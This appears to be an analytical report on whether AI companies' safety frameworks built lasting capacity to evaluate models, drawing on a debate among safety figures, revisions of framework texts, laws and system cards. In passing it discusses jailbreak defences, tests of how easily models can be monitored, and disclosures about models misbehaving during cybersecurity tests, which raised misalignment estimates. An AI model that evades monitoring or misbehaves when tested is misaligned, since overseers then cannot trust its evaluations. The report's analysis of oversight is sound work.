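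The biases in this debate were the opposite of the usual ones. Habryka thinks the effort that went into frameworks and evaluations was mostly wasted, so he means it as a criticism when he says that frameworks built the field. Karnofsky and Barnes were responding to that criticism, which gave them a reason to play down the frameworks' influence.

### How many people and how much money

Habryka says that people worried about AI catastrophe had to choose in 2023 between asking governments to slow AI development directly and asking companies and governments for if-then commitments. He favoured the first plan, but he says most of the resources went into the second. Under the second plan, evaluators such as METR and Apollo would supply the "ifs", and people inside companies and governments would work on the "thens". He called this choice the decision that most affected where people in AI safety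 worked. When another commenter said he was exaggerating, he estimated that plans of this kind had drawn about 60% of the field's talent and funding.

The 60% is a guess that covers policy work as well as testing, but Habryka had some first-hand evidence. He had assessed grants to METR and Apollo and talked to people who were thinking of joining them, and he remembered the argument for frameworks being central to those conversations. He also remembered evaluations and frameworks becoming fashionable at about the same time, though he was not overwhelmingly confident of this.

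Habryka had also said that most of Anthropic's safety efforts in 2024 and 2025 were oriented around the RSP, and that Anthropic employed almost half of all safety talent. Karnofsky, who had worked full-time on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, said this did not sound remotely right. He thought the RSP had organised a lot of safety work that would have made sense without it. Habryka agreed that he had overstated the ratio and soon lowered his estimate of the RSP's share of Anthropic's safety-related work to 15 to 20%. His examples of this work were cybersecurity, communications and the choice of which safeguards to build first, and he did not mention testing.

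The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the 60%. If Anthropic has half of the field's talent and the RSP drives at most 20% of its work, Anthropic adds at most 10 percentage points to the total. The field could then reach 60% only if everyone outside Anthropic worked on evaluations or frameworks. Habryka may have left company staff out of the 60%. That would remove the conflict, but the figure would then not cover the companies, where much of the testing happens.

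Habryka also wrote that no company had signed on to if-then commitments. GovAI counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, so he is right only if a promise that the company can rewrite does not count as a commitment. His doubts date back to at least 2023, when *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023) proposed discussing, among other topics, whether companies would follow through. But because he opposed the plan from the start, he has a reason to remember it as large and costly.

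In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that people supported METR and Apollo because the two groups' tests were supposed to be the "if" that triggered a "then". He offers this as his understanding of the strategy and gives no figures for money or staff.

### What people would have paid for anyway

Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments and attracted more resources at almost every point. He added that evaluations have several benefits that don't depend on such commitments.

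He was in a good position to know, because in 2023 he worked at Open Philanthropy, which gave Apollo its start-up grant. But he offered no figures, and he has an unusually large stake in how people judge Anthropic's policy, because he works for the company and is married to its president.

The dates support him for the field as a whole, since specialists were testing models at OpenAI and Anthropic before any framework existed. They support him less for METR, which hoped from early on that its measurements would become the basis for commitments. Habryka accepted that METR had worked on evaluations first, but said this was before evaluations became one of the most popular things to work on in AI safety.

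Both men could be right, because Habryka was mostly describing why people supported evaluators, and Karnofsky's reply suggests that many would have supported them without the frameworks. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $5 million, mainly because companies will need its tests to carry out their frameworks. Without frameworks, the donor would still have given $4 million so that governments knew what AI models could do. The frameworks would then be the main reason for the grant but would have added only $1 million to it.

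Habryka said people had joined evaluators partly because the work had a good fallback use if the plan for commitments failed. People attracted by that fallback might have joined without the plan, so his account suggests a substantial difference between the plan's importance as a motive and its effect on who joined.

Some of the money spent on evaluations might instead have gone to advocacy. Habryka wanted people to talk directly to policymakers about the risk of extinction, and another commenter thought the money should have paid for lobbying and public awareness. If donors had agreed with them in 2023, there would probably be fewer evaluators today. Karnofsky doubted that a campaign to slow AI immediately would have achieved much, but donors might still have funded one.

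The evidence about careers has a similar gap. The commenter aysja wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that this made working there more socially acceptable. If so, the policy helped Anthropic recruit, but many of the recruits presumably came to do work other than testing for dangerous capabilities.

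This testimony makes it likely that frameworks brought in some people and money that evaluators would otherwise have found later or not at all, though nobody in the exchange offered a good way to estimate how much. None of it suggests that the evaluation field exists only because of frameworks.

### METR's purpose and its staff

Barnes described METR's aim as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. To do that, METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to be an independent source of expertise. Barnes thought this aim had been broadly constant since METR began, but cautioned that Barnes's own memory might be misleading and that earlier descriptions might have emphasized conditional commitments more.

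In September 2023, ARC Evals, now METR, published a post calling frameworks "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. That original wording survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. In the more cautious version on its site, METR still expects widespread, high-quality frameworks to reduce the risk significantly, but says voluntary commitments will not be enough.

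By May 2024, METR said its top priority was the science of evaluations. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it wanted to develop methods for anyone who might need them, including governments, company teams and outside auditors. So Barnes seems to be right that METR has always wanted to measure dangerous abilities, but its expectations about who would act on the measurements have changed.

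Another commenter thought that METR and Apollo had moved substantially away from the if-then strategy at least a year before the exchange. This is at best partly true of METR. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's Chris Painter said that his team would work on the difficulties with frameworks that year, and it published a survey of frameworks that December. Nobody in the exchange spoke for Apollo.

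Habryka agreed that evaluators had gone back to using their tests to inform policymakers and the public, but maintained that frameworks had originally brought them much of their talent and funding. If he is right on both points, evaluators kept their staff after the original reason for hiring many of them had weakened, which would be good evidence of lasting capacity, at least in staffing.

It would be weaker evidence that their findings can affect decisions. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had strongly defended the first RSP, wrote in the same thread that the case for RSPs had depended on their becoming regulation. He now thinks this is extremely unlikely, and says the new policy relies on transparency instead. An evaluator can contribute to transparency by reporting a dangerous result, but someone else then has to decide to act on it.

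Barnes also disputed that METR had drained talent from other safety work, saying that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter disagreed and listed 14 employees who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on something related. Barnes went through the list name by name. Several had come straight from university, grantmaking or part-time work, which Barnes did not count as technical safety jobs.

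They were measuring different things. A graduate who had never held a safety job might have taken one elsewhere if METR had not made an offer, so people's previous jobs don't show what other projects lost. Neither said how many of these people had joined METR because of frameworks. METR is only part of the field, and one participant thought Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger than METR or Apollo.

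Barnes, who leads METR, has reasons to defend its record and stay on good terms with developers, because METR relies on donations and, as Barnes acknowledges, gets free model access from the companies it tests. But Barnes sold a personal stake in OpenAI to reduce conflicts of interest and has openly criticised the companies. After Anthropic had adopted its framework, Barnes wrote that companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside testing more than METR's capacity did, and that Anthropic could be doing substantially more. The first framework had not solved evaluators' problem with access, even if it had helped them recruit.

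### What Karnofsky thinks the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's most confident claim about the RSP's effects is that Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons are stronger than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. The defences rely on classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers made improved classifiers a priority largely because of pressure from the policy.

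Once the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude applied the same protections. These people had different managers and different opinions about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the RSP gave them a clear common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work.

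Karnofsky's account is better evidence than a general statement that the policy mattered, because he advised on the work and can explain how the policy changed it. He also says he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. But his clearest example of success is a safeguard, and he does not say that Anthropic would have had a smaller evaluation team, or none, without the RSP.

He thinks the results for security were mixed. The RSP led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers good. It also concentrated effort on a few measures against theft of the model's weights, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He worries that this displaced many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about whether the goal included stopping sophisticated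 insiders from stealing the weights.

If a public target can distort security work in this way, it could distort testing too. A team might put most of its effort into the capabilities a framework names and neglect a danger nobody foresaw when the company wrote the framework.

Karnofsky also says the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed protections that he thought it could not build in time without stopping or drastically slowing its work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

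Karnofsky is describing an incentive not to find danger that he experienced himself. He was arguing for removing the requirements that caused the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasise it. But admitting this about his own company's assessments is embarrassing, which makes his account more believable. He expects the new risk reports to be more honest because a finding of high risk no longer commits Anthropic to a pause.

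His claims about what the RSP did for evaluation are more modest:

- **Consequences:** As models did better on tests of dangerous abilities, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards, instead of only writing new tests. This suggests that frameworks made results matter more, even if the tests would have existed anyway.
- **Written risk assessments:** When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why they met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says it helped the company see where its defences were weakest. Since then, colleagues proposing to loosen a protection have often been reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.
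- **Outside review:** The new policy requires outside review of risk reports only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky hopes that even a distant requirement will push Anthropic to practise now and tell potential reviewers that there will be demand for their work. This is the most direct attempt he describes to use a framework to create evaluation capacity, but in February 2026 it was still mostly a plan.

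Karnofsky also thinks he and METR overestimated in 2023 how much the world would learn from capability tests. Anthropic adopted the May 2025 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and expects models to remain in it for a long time.

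The trial counts slightly in the frameworks' favour, because Anthropic paid for an expensive study of a danger it was already guarding against. The RSP may have been why, but the company could also have wanted to know whether it needed safeguards that were inconveniencing its customers.

### An evaluator's second thoughts

One person who has worked on several general capability evaluations, and contributed a task to METR's test suite, is now less proud of that work. The evaluator mainly criticizes METR's famous graph of time horizons, which they think is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public. They point to two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026, citing METR's measurements as evidence, that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks.

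The evaluator also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that trend as a schedule they had to keep, and AI companies might do the same with time horizons. One reader objected that METR published the graph only in March 2025, after several of the models on it had come out, and that progress depends on computing power and research whether or not anyone graphs it. Because of the publication date, the graph could not have influenced those early models, but it could have influenced later ones.

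Governments seem to learn from the graph, and the evaluator considers almost all of METR's other work very helpful, including its tests of how easily people can monitor what a model is doing. A developer has to make its model easier to oversee to do well on those tests, but it can extend a time horizon just by making the model more capable.

These doubts are about whether general capability tests are worth having, but they also bear on who would have paid for them. If investors find time horizons this useful, someone might well have funded a similar measurement without any framework.

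## What the framework texts and the laws require of evaluation

A written obligation might keep testing going if donors, researchers or executives lose interest in it. The wording also shows the least testing a company could do and still comply.

### Anthropic's testing rules, 2023 to 2026

The first version of the RSP required Anthropic to run a full set of tests whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also after every three months of improvements made after training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic also had to use 1% of compute for elicitation, and to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a factor of six below a danger threshold. A model that passed with that margin could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

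Anthropic did not meet all of these requirements. In its review of the first year, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late. It also had not designed its tests in one domain to show the sixfold margin, because its methods still could not predict such margins with confidence.

Version 2, in October 2024, dropped both the 1% and the sixfold figures and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. That explanation deserves some suspicion because Anthropic was relaxing its own deadline, but it is plausible, since a small team that is always running the next round of tests has little time to improve them.

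The new version replaced the numbers with a standard that left more to judgement. Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, instead of running tests specified in advance. When eliciting a model's abilities, it had to match the effort it expected from real attackers. Anthropic also added input from outside experts to its assessments. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. That promise had required the company to develop methods before it needed them.

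Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the testing schedule with a three-to-six-month schedule for risk reports. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, the latest revision, each report must include capability evaluations of every model it covers. Anthropic also promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. The main text has no compute trigger and no standard for elicitation.

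Between reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Anthropic therefore still has to employ people who can test its models and write a reasoned account of the risk at least twice a year. But version 3 weakened a reason to make those tests good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the old promise to hold back unsafe models, so a test that could convincingly rule out danger was very useful to the company. Under version 3, Anthropic can report that it is unsure and continue.

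### When Anthropic has to let outsiders in

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a risk report when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the second condition is met. Since April 2026, the trust, a body outside the board that helps oversee the company, has also had the power to request a review whether or not the two conditions hold.

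Once a review is required, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust's approval. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part.

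The threshold that triggers these requirements is hard to measure. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. To measure this, testers need the company's records across several generations of models and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, so examining a single model is not enough. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February.

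It is now unclear whether the first condition has been met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But the review rule applies to models, and the day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that no existing model triggers a review.

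Redactions could easily satisfy the second condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Those redactions were to METR's own publication, but an outsider would struggle to judge a risk report with similar gaps.

GovAI criticised version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy for rarely requiring outside review. It argued that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework", since the company sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact. Anthropic had already said that no well-established organisations existed to do such reviews. GovAI thought that a promise to work with such organisations could help create them, and that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. The policy still has no such minimum,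 though it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that the work has enough resources.

GovAI's overall view became more favourable as it studied the policy. It valued the requirement to explain the risks of internal models, which no other frontier company did in a structured way. Its complaint about outside review is also weaker now, because Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report before any rule clearly required it to, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes. This suggests willingness, but Anthropic could decline to do it again.

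A binding promise is not always necessary to build capacity, and in one case a public goal with no penalty seems to have been enough. In February, Anthropic set a non-binding goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system to do this and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded the result itself, and the system tests safeguards rather than what a model can do.

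### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, divides testing into two stages. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that staff can repeat on many models to get a sign that a threshold may be close. Deep dives check those signs with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI must therefore maintain some reusable tests, but it decides how thorough a deep dive has to be.

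*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated OpenAI's treatment of elicitation the best of any company's. OpenAI's testers must send their findings to an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI judges it necessary and finds testers who are good enough. The first version of the framework also required a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but the current one does not.

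Google DeepMind made several of its requirements vaguer between the second and third versions of its framework, both from 2025. In the second, it illustrated its threshold for AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but in the third it referred only to "historical rates". It had also promised to update safety cases through red-teaming, but now said that it might update them if monitoring made it necessary. Finally, it replaced the names of three oversight councils with a general reference to an appropriate governance function.

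The 2026 version moved partly in the other direction. Its alert thresholds and lower tier of capability levels give Google DeepMind more points at which it needs a measurement. Outside evaluators gain little, because their role was discretionary in the third version and the new tiers do not change that.

### What scores and checklists measure

In its March 2025 survey of twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine, rules on when or how often to test in nine, and an intention to elicit models' full abilities in seven. Ten included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party. METR counted whether each element appeared, so frameworks that look similar in the survey could contain anything from a detailed schedule to a brief statement of intent.

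Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the companies had committed to. They used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if a company's framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, if the framework met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what the company "may" do. One researcher scored three of the four areas the criteria covered, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

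Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

The scores for outside scrutiny were mostly low:

| What the framework promises | Result |
|---|---|
| Outsiders review or help design the capability tests | No company above 25% |
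| Outsiders repeat the company's capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| Outside evaluators can report without interference | All twelve at 0% |
| External audit or third-party review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, the rest 25% or below |

Anthropic's high audit score was for a roughly annual check of whether it had followed its own procedures, which does not cover the quality of its tests. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored high after promising annual audits of its compliance, but SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

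The study's findings seem to conflict with METR's survey on how often companies have to test. METR found rules on timing in nine frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues scored seven companies at 10% or less because those companies had not committed to a regular schedule. Some companies revised their frameworks between the two studies, but much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. A promise to test "before deployment" is a rule about timing, but it does not require the company to test again six months later.

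A score describes a document and cannot measure a company's capacity. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could promise an audit and then hire a weak auditor, or test carefully without writing much down. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its test results.

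The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its results do not apply to version 3. Anthropic was the only company to get full marks for testing frequency, because it tied its tests to both time and compute, but it has since removed the compute trigger. It would probably score higher now on freedom from interference, where every company scored zero, because its outside reviewers can now publish their criticisms. Whether version 3 is weaker or stronger overall depends partly on whether the mandatory review ever happens.

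### What the laws add

The laws that drew on these frameworks differ in what they require.

| Law | Publication | Testing | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, plus a report with each new frontier model | The developer has to follow its own framework and summarise its assessments | It has to describe how it uses them, but can choose not to |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework | Much as in California | No requirement to use them |
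| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Mainly reports to regulators | Required, to the state of the art | Required by the Code, with exceptions |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must follow these frameworks, but the law does not specify a test, a pass mark or a minimum number of testers. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. For example, a prosecutor would have trouble showing that a company had broken a promise to consult outsiders "as appropriate".

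Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law. The act sets a faster deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so it cannot explain any testing that companies have done so far.

The European rules go further than the other texts, and the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring evaluation capacity itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies can sign the more detailed Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate staff, time, computing power and access to the model. They must also bring in qualified independent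 evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no one suitable.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act but can propose another way to do so.

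### Can a company loosen its policy and still have to test?

Two changes to company frameworks show how far the laws can make up for a weaker policy. In version 3 of its framework, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. It also removed references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for these removals in the policy. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

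Neither change ended the company's legal duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic therefore still has to address these risks in the framework it files under that law. The EU Code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, whatever their own policies cover. OpenAI signed the Code, so it still has to assess a risk much like the one it dropped.

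The protection is much weaker when a company keeps a danger on its list but tests for it less. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It then has to follow only the new version. The law could even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

Anthropic already sets out its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues left it out of their scoring because they judged it less comprehensive than version 2.2 of the RSP. If the compliance document is the one a court would enforce, the more detailed testing promises in the RSP remain largely voluntary. Anthropic can change them without weakening the compliance document.

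The claim that law has made evaluation capacity durable is strongest in Europe, because the duty to test there does not depend on what a company has promised. But the enforcement powers are only four months old, and officials have to decide what "adequate" staff and "state of the art" testing mean. California's law makes it hard for a company to stop assessing catastrophic risks, but the company could replace an expensive trial with a set of multiple-choice questions and explain the change.

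If Anthropic keeps publishing its risk reports, the RSP may be only part of the reason. GovAI notes that the reports contain much the same information that companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks existing law is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside companies. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, the closest access it has offered outsiders. Version 3.4 of the RSP does not require this. Anthropic made the promise separately and could withdraw it without changing its framework.

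## How companies test their own models, and whether findings change decisions

Companies can test more than their policies require, or less, so the policies alone don't show what companies do. Most frontier testing happens inside the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, and 68% were internal.

### Eight developers compared

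The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. One area, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models at the time. It is more relevant here than the overall score, which also reflects military contracts and whistleblower policies.

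| Company | First framework | Evaluation staff | Published risk tests | Risk assessment | Overall (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Several teams, including a frontier red team | Biology, cyber, AI research | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Several teams, including Preparedness until the disputed 2026 reorganisation | Biology, cyber, AI research | C+ | 2.28 |
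| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | In-house staff who run early warning tests | Biology, cyber, AI research | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | February 2025 | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team | Biology, cyber, AI research | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team | Biology, cyber | D- | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | None | A safety centre with at least ten technical staff, focused on product safety | None | F | 0.88 |
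| Alibaba Cloud | None | A model-level team and a company security team | None | F | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | None | No details in the index | None | F | 0.47 |

The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tested carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade. The institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five companies answered, and it could not verify their answers. Reviewers also decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

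The four companies with the best risk assessment grades all tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, but reached different conclusions. Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7. It also tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. It concluded that the model needed strong safeguards but could not help create new kinds of weapon. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. In one test, OpenAI asked the model three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared its score with those of 12 people with PhDs.

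Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate, usable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages were not complete enough. It placed the model below even the alert threshold. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. The models can't be ranked from these results because each company set a different threshold.

In cybersecurity, Opus 4.7 solved 96% of 35 hacking exercises on a single attempt. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High because it was much better at carrying attacks through to the end, but not Critical, because it could not build a complete working attack on well-defended real systems by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold, but after more testing the company concluded it was still below the critical level. Meta rated the cyber risk from Muse Spark moderate.

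Companies differed most in how they tested whether a model can automate AI research. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each taken its senior staff at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in a public test, leaving out two that needed internet access. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not base its decision on them. It looked instead at whether its models were improving unusually fast, and its Responsible Scaling Officer judged from employees' experience whether Opus 4.7 could replace researchers. All three companies and Meta concluded that their models fell short of the relevant threshold. xAI published no tests of this kind for Grok 4.1.

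The leading companies have since released stronger models, and some assessments have become less reassuring. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, from June 2026, could help with known biological and chemical weapons but not new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was more confident that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and METR's outside tests supported this conclusion.

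Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold for new weapons, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Do companies with frameworks test more?

All five companies in the index that had a safety framework published tests of whether their flagship model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while none of the four without a framework did. One of those four, the French company Mistral, also got an F for risk assessment.

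A company can run much the same tests without a framework. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the risks of Opus 4.7, but Z.ai presented its score as an ordinary benchmark result. Z.ai had not published a threshold at which a high score would call for stronger safeguards.

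Companies already concerned about safety may have adopted frameworks first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were testing for dangerous abilities before they had frameworks. They were also among the companies with the most capable models, which gave them more to test for. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose which companies to include. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses these frontier risks, so Chinese developers had less legal pressure to publish this kind of test.

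Meta is the company most likely to have changed because of its framework. It adopted one late, and by 2026 it was publishing detailed tests in three areas. It also rose from sixth to fourth in the index between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. But Meta had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test for several of these dangers, and it expanded its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The promise or the deadlines could also explain the improvement.

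xAI, which faced the same February 2025 deadline as Meta, published a framework, but reviewers found no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions. The company fell from fourth to seventh in the index. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither had published a framework by the time of the index.

Comparing different dangers at one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and the institute found no manipulation tests in the GPT-5.5 system card. The card did include extensive tests in the three categories OpenAI kept. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, and the company studied whether Gemini could change the beliefs of human participants. This is the pattern to expect if commitments keep companies testing.

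Anthropic is a counterexample. It tested Opus 4.7 for cyber operations, which its framework no longer mentions, and for political manipulation, for which the framework has no category. In the manipulation tests, the model had to run campaigns to suppress votes and to polarise a country, against varying levels of resistance from a simulated platform. Anthropic evidently did not need a commitment in its framework to run these tests.

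OpenAI may also still be assessing manipulation, as the European Code of Practice requires, without publishing the results. Or it may have dropped persuasion from the framework because it had already lost interest in testing it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a framework's effect on what OpenAI publishes than on what it can test.

### Has OpenAI's testing capacity lasted?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can shorten a test of thousands of questions, but it shortens a trial in which novices learn laboratory skills much less.

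OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the outside evaluator with the longest continuous access to GPT-5.5 before release had it for between two and three weeks. By contrast, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Many OpenAI employees were also already using GPT-5.5 before the outside tests finished, so the tests could not have prevented harm from that early use.

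Testers working to a deadline may have to accept weaker evidence. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* gives the example of a test that should be run ten times. Technical problems spoil three of the runs, and because everyone else is ready to launch, the company reports five runs instead of repeating the test. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error grows from about 16 percentage points (√(0.25/10)) to about 22 (√(0.25/5)).

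Leadership of the work has also changed repeatedly. Aleksander Madry, the first head of the Preparedness team, moved to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but left the role in 2025, and OpenAI advertised for a new head that December. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute had already urged OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The dispute over whether the company had disbanded the team or only reorganised it followed in August 2026.

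By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' October 2026 article *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. Robinson was well placed to see how test results became public claims. His resignation shows that one senior person lost confidence, but not which tests, if any, got worse.

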